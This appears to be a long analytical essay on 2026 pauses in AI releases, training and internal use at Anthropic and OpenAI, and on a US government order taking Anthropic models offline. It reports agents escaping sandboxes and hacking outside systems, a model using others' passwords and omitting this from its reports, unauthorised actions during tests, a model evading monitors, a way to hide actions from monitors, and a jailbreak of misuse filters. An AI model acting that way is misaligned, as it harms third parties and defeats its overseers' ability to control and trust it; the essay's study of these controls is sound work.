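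The condition concerns the filters, so even a perfectly well-behaved new model would have to wait. This makes sense for misuse, because a model that faithfully does what people ask would also do what a criminal asks, and making it more obedient would not help. Tying the condition to the filters also meant that Anthropic made the decision before it had a finished model and a launch date, when the pressure to go ahead is weaker.

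Amodei still argues that stopping AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He wants developers to slow down enough to manage the risks, and he says the outcome depends partly on whether they are willing, or obliged, to hold back a model when something looks wrong. A pause on general releases is fairly consistent with this view because it lets research continue.

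He also hopes that other companies will follow. Under his "Race to the Top" theory, a company with good safety practices attracts better staff, and its rivals copy the practices to compete for them. He asks candidates who accept a job at Anthropic because of some practice to tell the companies they turned down. OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-6 Astra, five months after Mythos Preview, is the kind of imitation he has in mind, but it is weak evidence for his theory. OpenAI had its own rules on dangerous hacking skills and its own reasons to fear a scandal, and it might have restricted the model whatever Anthropic did.

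A pause on releases is also harder to copy than a restricted launch. A company that vets customers for a dangerous function loses some sales, but holding back every new model could drive the customers who always want the best one to rivals that don't pause. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, but a pause of a few weeks is little evidence of how long it would hold out if a competitor pulled well ahead.

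### Why these stops were affordable

| Stop | What prompted it | What customers could still use | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, 2024 | Researchers showed that malware could read its records | Windows without Recall | A redesigned version in April 2025 |
| Siri upgrade, 2025 | It failed too often | The existing Siri | A postponement to the following year |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Anthropic's less capable models | Access for selected defenders |
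| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Deception and overstepping in OpenAI's tests | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| Anthropic's general releases, November 2026 | Misuse filters that were not good enough | Claude Fable 5.2, released three weeks earlier | No new general releases until the filters improve |

In all five cases the company already had something to sell, which probably matters more than anything else they have in common. Gangwar notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and two further models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, shortly before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI still had its income after giving up the improvement. A start-up with one product and a few months of money left would have found the same decision far harder, and OpenAI might have too if a rival had just overtaken it.

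Frequent releases also make it easier to cancel a model. A company that releases one major model a year will have nothing new that year if it cancels it. OpenAI, by contrast, released a replacement in November. But frequent releases leave less time to test each model, so they may also make bad models more common.

None of the companies had customers who relied on the product or model it held back, either. No business had come to depend on GPT-6.1 Astra, and no users had become emotionally attached to it. Apple came closest to having dependent customers, because people had bought phones partly on the basis of its advertisements, and it was also the company that customers sued.

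The cases differ more in the role testing played. Apple and OpenAI each found that a product fell short of some standard. Microsoft either had no test that caught the flaw in Recall or ignored the result of one that did. Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview was a judgement about what the world's software could withstand, which no test of the model alone could have settled. A test that can block a launch makes it easier to stop because staff can point to a result. Without one, they have to argue from unease, as GPT-4o's testers did.

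### A company that sets the bar can move it

OpenAI set the standard GPT-6.1 Astra had to meet, ran the tests and judged the results. It could have lowered the standard when the model failed, or afterwards for the next model.

Outsiders who see only that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra can't easily tell why it cancelled the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-6 Astra hides an obstacle in 5% of the tasks where it meets one and GPT-6.2 Astra does so in 10%. If GPT-6.1 Astra did it in 20%, a fixed limit of 15% would explain both decisions. If GPT-6.1 Astra did it in only 8%, OpenAI released a model that was worse on this measure than the one it had cancelled, so it either moved the limit or had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra for overstepping instead. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the cancelled model's scores next to its successor's.

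Anthropic's pause has a similar weakness. Almost any change to a filter improves it in some way, so the promise means little unless someone specifies how much harmful use the filters must catch and how to measure it.

Launch standards that can change have some advantages. Sycophancy was not on OpenAI's list of tests in April 2025, and a company that could block a launch only for faults on such a list would have to release a model even if it found a new kind of fault. Developers may also be tempted to train towards a published limit, which is the danger Barez described. These are good reasons to let a company add tests and tighten its limits, but much weaker reasons to let it loosen a limit in private after a model has failed.

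One remedy is to let outsiders see the results without publishing all of them. Amodei proposes that companies bring in independent evaluators and give them the same kind of access employees have, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. The evaluators could see whether a limit had changed between two models. They could not necessarily stop a launch, but they would make it harder for a company to claim it had applied the same standard as before.

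### Withheld from customers, available to staff

A developer can make heavy use of a model it never sells. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.1 already existed in early September, some weeks before OpenAI announced that it would not release the model to the public. OpenAI also used GPT-6.2 internally before releasing it.

How much this matters depends on why the company held the model back. The worry about Mythos Preview was mainly that criminals would use it to attack computers. Keeping it from the general public prevents most of that danger, as long as nobody steals the weights and the approved users don't misuse it. Anthropic's own staff can use such a model to look for flaws, and they have little reason to commit crimes with it.

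GPT-6.1 Astra was different because the danger came from the model itself. An agent that uses other people's passwords and leaves this out of its report is a problem for anyone who uses it. The risk may be greater for OpenAI's engineers than for most customers, because an agent inside the company might work on the code that trains the next model or on the systems that monitor other agents. Cancelling the public launch of such a model protects customers but not the developer's own systems.

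Jain seemed to recognise this. Ray reports that she said OpenAI wanted to develop its models safely whether its staff or the public were using them. For GPT-6 Astra, the company's rules had already required extra safeguards on internal use, including closer isolation, monitoring of everything the model did, and a restricted period before staff could use it as a coding agent. If the fault is in the model's behaviour, those rules are more useful than cancelling a launch, but outsiders have to rely on the company's word that staff follow them.

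Anthropic has tried a modest version of the same idea. Alongside the pause on releases, Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. He called the wait an experiment. Two weeks is enough time to run many tests, but probably not enough to notice a fault that appears only after months of use.

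## Can a company pause training or internal use?

Cancelling a launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, keeps a model away from customers but leaves it running inside the company. This posed little risk when models could only chat, because an employee could end the conversation if an unreleased model wrote something offensive. Models now also work as agents that run code, open files and browse the web, including during training and testing, so an unreleased model can damage other people's computers.

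The danger is much greater in reinforcement learning, where a model can attempt tasks with real tools, than in pretraining, where it only predicts text. The model normally works in a *sandbox*, an environment closed off from real systems. But training that rewards finishing the task can also reward getting out of the sandbox, if that is the easiest way to finish.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks in a practice environment. The agents escaped the environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a download site for AI models, which had no part in the test. According to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026), the incident caught OpenAI's officials unaware.

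Other companies had similar trouble that summer. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed that a model it was still developing had hacked another organisation's system, and blamed a mistake by an outside testing company. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Holding back a launch could not have prevented these incidents, because they all happened during testing, which a cautious developer does more of.

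### Two weeks without reinforcement learning

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped running its frontier models in its research computing clusters immediately after the Hugging Face incident, wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. This kind of pause works quickly because a model can act only while it is running, and little is lost because switching it off leaves the weights and checkpoints intact.

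Switching things back on took much longer. OpenAI restored a limited way to run code fairly soon, then reviewed its research projects one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Some needed only the new controls, and others had to change how they worked.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The pause was over by 18 August, when the company described it. Engineers used the time to attack their own research systems to find weaknesses and to expand their monitoring of training. They also strengthened the sandboxes around model-written code, cut risky work off from the internet, and removed permanent permissions that staff and software didn't need.

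OpenAI says the new standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026 comes to about $137 million a day. If the pause left a tenth of that computing capacity idle, two weeks would have wasted about $190 million. The true figure could be much lower, because chips that aren't needed for reinforcement learning can do other work.

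### Astra and the Critical threshold

In early August OpenAI found a second reason to slow down. It was developing a model called Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, the company concluded it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest capability threshold in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI first published the framework, its rules for handling dangerous abilities, in December 2023.

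OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-defended, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target.

The company announced its conclusion on 7 August and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The framework required the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this slowdown might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had already kept Claude Mythos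 Preview from the general public for that reason in April, so the suggestion is right only if it refers to slowing development.

OpenAI tightened security around Astra before it knew whether the model met the Critical threshold. In April 2025, by contrast, it had launched an update to GPT-4o even though some testers felt the model was slightly off, because nobody had shown that anything was wrong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says that Astra does meet the threshold. The model had scored 100% on a standard test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that it might have seen the answers in training, so the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous best model, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. If OpenAI had waited for this evidence before tightening security,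 it would have worked on a Critical model under weaker controls for another 25 days.

OpenAI resumed Astra's development in stages. On 18 August, many projects involving the model were still waiting to move into more secure environments, and the company was moving safety and alignment research first. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold. The company restarted that run on 28 August but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

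The large run was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back probably did little to delay the September release. OpenAI attributes the release's delay to work on protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model, but doesn't say how long the delay lasted. The company had a strong financial reason to keep it short. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw sales of AI for defending computer systems as a critical source of revenue, and Astra was its best model for that work.

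### What did the September pause cover?

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, another model got past OpenAI's controls. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the model, an agent learning to search the web, was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. Instead, it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the live internet.

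OpenAI had relied on a *safety case*, a reasoned argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. It depended on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The first assumption was wrong, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that an automatic shut-off had also failed.

OpenAI stopped the affected training run, and later widened the pause to its other work. It announced the pause hours after disclosing, on Friday 25 September, that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites that summer. In one case, agents looking at material from the Securities and Exchange Commission had posted public information elsewhere on the internet without being told to. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*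 (Condon, 2026) therefore presents the pause alongside those incidents. OpenAI's own report attributes the pause to the event of 20 September. Embarrassment over the government websites may still have contributed to the wider pause, since the company had at first stopped only one run.

The wider pause covered "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for OpenAI's most capable models. *Inference* means running a model, whether for a customer, a test or a member of staff. The September pause was broader than the summer one because employees also lost the use of the strongest agents. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* confirms that OpenAI had to restart both reinforcement learning and internal use. It is less clear whether OpenAI interrupted any pretraining. Customers appear to have kept access to GPT-6 Astra throughout.

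Training resumed on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The wider pause had lasted about six days. OpenAI announced the restart three weeks later, on 23 October.

Before resuming, OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired. The company also barred internet access during frontier training. Some agents therefore ran even during the pause, because OpenAI needed them to check the repairs. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other organisations use. Brotli's programmers had fixed the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. Sandboxes rely partly on other people's software, so a developer can't secure one entirely by itself.

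OpenAI had promised to restart only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Six days seems short for that, but it may have been enough because the company had done much of the rebuilding in August and now had a particular gap to close. OpenAI alone decided when it was confident. According to Condon, it also said it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged, which was probably realistic. Three days after disclosing the government website incidents, it also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, Beaumont reported.

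### Thirty minutes to raise the alarm, thirty to clear it

On 18 August, after the first pause, OpenAI had published new rules for stopping its agents. Before July, it had monitored its riskiest internal work but not every training run or test in which a model used tools. It now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools.

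The first layer of monitoring consists of small detectors that use little compute and check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. When a detector flags something unusual, it passes the case to automated investigators that use more compute. These examine the agent's actions and any reasoning it wrote down for signs of data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to get round the safeguards.

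Suppose the system detects at 2 am that an agent may be breaking into another network. OpenAI aims to issue an alert by 2:30. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who have until 3 am to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

The best feature of this rule is that when nobody is sure whether the work is safe, staff who want it to continue have to show that it is. The people on duty can also pause the work without first contacting the chief executive, as O'Brien and colleagues had recommended in their work on planning for a withdrawal.

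Its biggest weakness is that software can do a lot in an hour. Tay sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes when Microsoft accidentally reconnected it, and an agent that has found a way into a computer may need much less time than that to do harm. The hour also starts only when the monitoring system raises a concern, which may be some time after the agent began to misbehave.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes OpenAI's pause as automatic, but OpenAI wrote in August that teams are "expected" to pause the work, which is easier to ignore than an automatic stop. OpenAI added an automatic stop to the public version of Astra, and said in September that this resembled its internal monitoring. The hour is therefore probably a backstop for cases the faster system misses. The failed shut-off on 20 September suggests that a backstop is necessary.

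OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If running agents in a training project costs $50 million, monitoring them costs another $10 million. That is a large expense for a company short of chips, and unlike the cost of a two-week pause, it is ongoing. But monitoring lets a developer stop one agent and leave the rest running. Without it, a developer that suspects a problem may have to stop everything, as OpenAI did in July, because it can't tell which work is affected.

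The company also moved one decision earlier. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model like Astra must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. This requirement might have kept a model with GPT-6.1 Astra's faults away from OpenAI's engineers as well as its customers, provided the evaluation measured those faults.

All of these rules depend on noticing misbehaviour, and that may be getting harder. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This could mean that Astra behaved better, or that it behaved the same way but revealed less in its reasoning. Astra's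 good results on other alignment tests make the first explanation more likely.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw affecting its main safeguards, but Reuters reported that the groups had not checked the fixes.

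### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic revealed around the beginning of September that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan reports that the pause came after two incidents in late July, including the one in the UK test.

Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 had shown "motivated reasoning". The model assumed at the start that it was in a simulation and kept believing this after finding evidence that it was connected to the live internet. This error is dangerous in an agent practising cyberattacks, because the agent will treat real computers as part of the exercise. Developers also have a reason to cut the internet connection physically or by default, since an agent may misread every warning that it has left the test.

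The company did cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April, and built a system that monitors agents for escape attempts. If an action looks like an escape attempt, the system blocks it, ends the task and then alerts a person. This will sometimes end a harmless task, but a developer can easily rerun a training task.

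In the November essay announcing Anthropic's pause on general releases, Amodei also described two delays to work inside the company. Anthropic had delayed full internal use of one frontier model, limiting what staff could do with it while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. It had also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

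The press sometimes confused the pause on pretraining with the pause on releases. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. But the passage that *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes from the essay is about a model that Anthropic had not yet begun to pretrain. The pause on releases had no fixed length.

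Anthropic wanted to delay pretraining mainly to have time to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. A model can't hack anything while it is learning to predict text, but its weights can be stolen, so better security is most useful if it is in place before training starts. Some alignment work also has to happen early. OpenAI credits part of Astra's better behaviour to changes in its pretraining data, and a developer can't make that kind of change after pretraining.

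Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. The earlier pauses at both companies came only after agents had caused trouble. When those pauses were announced, the OpenAI employee who posts as roon welcomed them and added, "Next time let's do it proactively". Anthropic's November decision was proactive in that sense. Amodei said the company could extend the delay if its safety work was not good enough by January.

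According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research whenever the model "advances the frontier". During the wait, researchers can still test the model and use older models for their research. Amodei presents the wait as a small first step towards preventing full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

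### How much of the work stopped?

In each of these cases, most of the company carried on, though "OpenAI pauses training" sounds as if the whole company had stopped.

| Stop | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Work that met the new security rules | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest run | One planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | Until 28 August |
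| OpenAI, September 2026 | Other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Agents testing the repairs, and apparently customers' access | About six days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Some training of unreleased models | Other research and products | Several weeks |
| Anthropic's next model | Pretraining | Research, and work on existing models | At least six weeks, from November |
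| Anthropic's wait | Using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Testing the new model, and research with older ones | 14 days for each such model |

Pausing only part of the work made sense for the security problems, because OpenAI wanted to keep agents out of off-limits systems and a project with no tools or internet connection posed little danger of that. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that smaller training runs continued while the largest was on hold. OpenAI was using them to check its safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour, which it needed before it could restart the large run.

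A partial pause is a much weaker way to slow AI development, because researchers can move to other projects and can often take the idle chips with them. Outsiders also find it hard to tell a partial pause from an ordinary gap between projects. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next few weeks refining those models anyway. That is plausible, since the company had released two versions of a new model on 9 November. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead, somebody inside the company would probably expose it.

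Young has a point, because hundreds of employees would notice a big secret training run. But an employee could not easily expose what Archimedes suspected. If Anthropic had no urgent plans to start in November, its statement would be true, but the delay would have disrupted its work very little. Anthropic could answer the question by showing an outside evaluator its earlier schedule. According to Johnson, evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture already work inside the company.

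### Six weeks or three days?

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would be nearly half its lead. He also says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has a computer model of how AI research might speed up as AI does more of it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in this model, the pretraining delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

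The estimate is so low because Anthropic delayed a training run but continued its research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next model would make Anthropic's researchers 7% faster. If they get it six weeks late, they lose 7% of six weeks' progress, or about three days. Meanwhile they keep finding better training methods, which the run that starts in January can use. The next model arrives late but is probably better than it would have been, and the models after it arrive almost on time.

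Lifland and Amodei are measuring different things. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security before it had new weights to protect, and a six-week pause provides all of that time. But Lifland's argument does weaken Amodei's claim about the race. If Anthropic's researchers keep working, the company should fall less than six weeks behind its rivals in research. It may lose more ground in sales, because customers compare the models they can buy today.

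Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have more effect than a six-week delay if Anthropic keeps it up. If the wait applied throughout a period in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The wait applies again with each new frontier model, and it directly interrupts the process in which one model helps to build the next.

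The wait would also set research back further as models improved. If a new model made research 50% faster, the company could do in a little over nine days what would take 14 with the old model. Each wait would then delay research by nearly five days, and a few waits would add up to Lifland's two weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that if this requirement began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, it would delay fully automated research by about two months and automated office work by three and a half to five months.

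These figures come from a simulation of events that have never happened, and Lifland says they are very uncertain. The difference between two days and three is too uncertain to plan around. The ranking of the measures is more believable than the numbers, because delaying one run leaves most research untouched, while a repeated wait keeps each new model out of the most important research.

### The case for slowing down together

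Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, called the summer pauses "a good first step". He told Nolan that developers needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of separate decisions made as problems arose. He also thought the companies had not yet used the extra time to build serious preventive controls.

A company that pauses alone delays only its own work, and its rivals can use the time to catch up. If they all pause for six weeks, nobody loses ground. In summer 2026 the two leading companies came close to this by accident, since each had incidents in July and paused for some weeks afterwards. They can't rely on that happening again, so they would need a mechanism for coordinating pauses. Each company would also want proof that the others had stopped, because a rival that secretly kept training would gain the most. In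 their letter "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,100 employees of leading developers asked the US government to help build such a mechanism, and Anthropic has said it wants one that is lawful and verifiable.

Lifland doubts that American companies could slow down enough even if they all agreed to. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and the American lead over China is far shorter. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international agreement. If that failed because China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

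In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Anthropic's strategy. Amodei admits that his "Race to the Top" works better if Anthropic is in the lead, but staying there also encourages everyone else to go faster. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks this is a bad trade-off for the world.

RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defended Anthropic with a rough calculation. If a company believes that powerful AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if it builds it first, but only 60% if a rival does, then stopping alone would make things worse, even though a 20% chance of disaster is terrible. The reasoning is valid if the numbers are right. But every company can believe it is the careful one, and if they all reason this way, none of them stops. An agreement that bound them all would remove this reason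 for continuing, so the calculation supports Adler's position at least as well as Anthropic's.

Both companies had said this before the summer's incidents. In June 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development. OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, not "private companies acting alone". But shortly before OpenAI announced its September pause, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and intended to stay ahead.

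## What happened when governments ordered AI services offline?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its two best models offline. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. About three months later, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

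Other governments had already restricted AI services. Italy's data-protection authority kept ChatGPT out of the country for about four weeks in 2023, and Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked the chatbot Grok in January 2026. Two weeks after the Anthropic order, the White House also got OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is in the same class as Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking skills. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to approved partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went on general sale, with filters meant to catch requests for help with cyberattacks and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

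Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable that week. Its researchers found a *jailbreak*, a way around the model's filters, and told Anthropic. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a conversation about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

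A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. An official said the talks had begun hours earlier. The deadline for the request passed with both models still running. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick with an order that took effect immediately. Users had lost access by about 10 pm.

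### Why Anthropic cut off every customer

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to anyone abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including people in the United States who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. He did not order a complete shutdown. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says he threatened criminal and civil penalties.

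Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. It already used internet addresses to block users in hostile countries, but an address gives only a rough location and doesn't reveal nationality. If an American programmer and a French colleague on a work visa shared a Boston office and a company account, the order would allow Anthropic to serve only the American, but their requests would look much the same.

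The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) warned that such a control could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The damage was limited because few businesses can have come to depend on Fable in three days, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that customers whose software automatically adopted the newest model might still face interruptions. Organisations using Mythos to protect their systems probably lost more. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms had access to it through Anthropic's programme for defenders.

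### A licence to answer questions

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS doesn't have to publish a draft rule or invite comments first. It had previously used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A regulation lets BIS demand a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

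The regulation was a poor fit for Lutnick's letter, because it concerns particular countries and the letter applied worldwide, including to Canadians and Germans. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since someone who sends Fable a question gets text back and never receives the weights. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked that power.

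Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might respond that access gives away part of the technology, since a foreign company could send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic had itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from one.

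Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was plausible, partly because a model's instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled technology. But he was writing before Bloomberg published the letter, in which Lutnick restricted the models themselves and didn't mention any particular kind of answer. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Given the published text, Bullock's view seems more likely to be right.

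Lutnick could act without the agreement of other departments. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but a letter imposing a licence requirement doesn't need their approval.

### Was Anthropic reckless?

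A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had brought the order on itself by not taking the flaw seriously (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote that a trusted partner had shown how to get round Fable's safeguards and that the result approached a working cyber weapon. He also wrote that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fortune (2026) reported that officials called the controls a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation.

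Anthropic replied on the night of the shutdown, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It described the flaw as narrow and said the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It wrote that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

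Anthropic later published stronger evidence from tests of less capable models. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's first statement omitted this, which made the finding sound slightly milder than it was. But every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

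Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but other researchers who had Amazon's report could check it, and the government has published nothing that contradicts it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a randomly chosen reviewer. Anthropic's public case on the technical question is still much stronger than the government's.

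Officials may have worried less about this flaw than about the model behind the filters. Fable has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, so someone who found a much broader jailbreak would gain far more than they could get from GPT-5.5. One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the level Mythos had set. This was a sensible reason for extra care, but it applied equally before the launch, and a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection.

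The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get round and was available only to approved partners. An earlier dispute may explain that better. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos access, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". If so, Amazon's warning may only have brought forward something the government was already considering.

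Political hostility could also have contributed. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or to control autonomous weapons, and the administration had responded by calling the company a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. Officials denied any connection between the dispute and the order. Two weeks later they also approached OpenAI, which is some evidence that they were worried about more than one disliked company, although they made a request rather than issuing an order.

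The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved on Friday. Officials told Fox Business that the company had dismissed their concerns and claimed Amodei was away at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat, that executives were in touch within 15 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic's complaint about the lack of detail is only partly convincing, because Amazon had already told the company about a jailbreak, though Anthropic may not have known that this was what the officials meant.

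A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Pausing Fable for a weekend would have been less disruptive than losing it for almost three weeks. But Anthropic would have been withdrawing a product because of an unexplained phone call, and other officials could then have made the same demand.

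### What changed before the models came back

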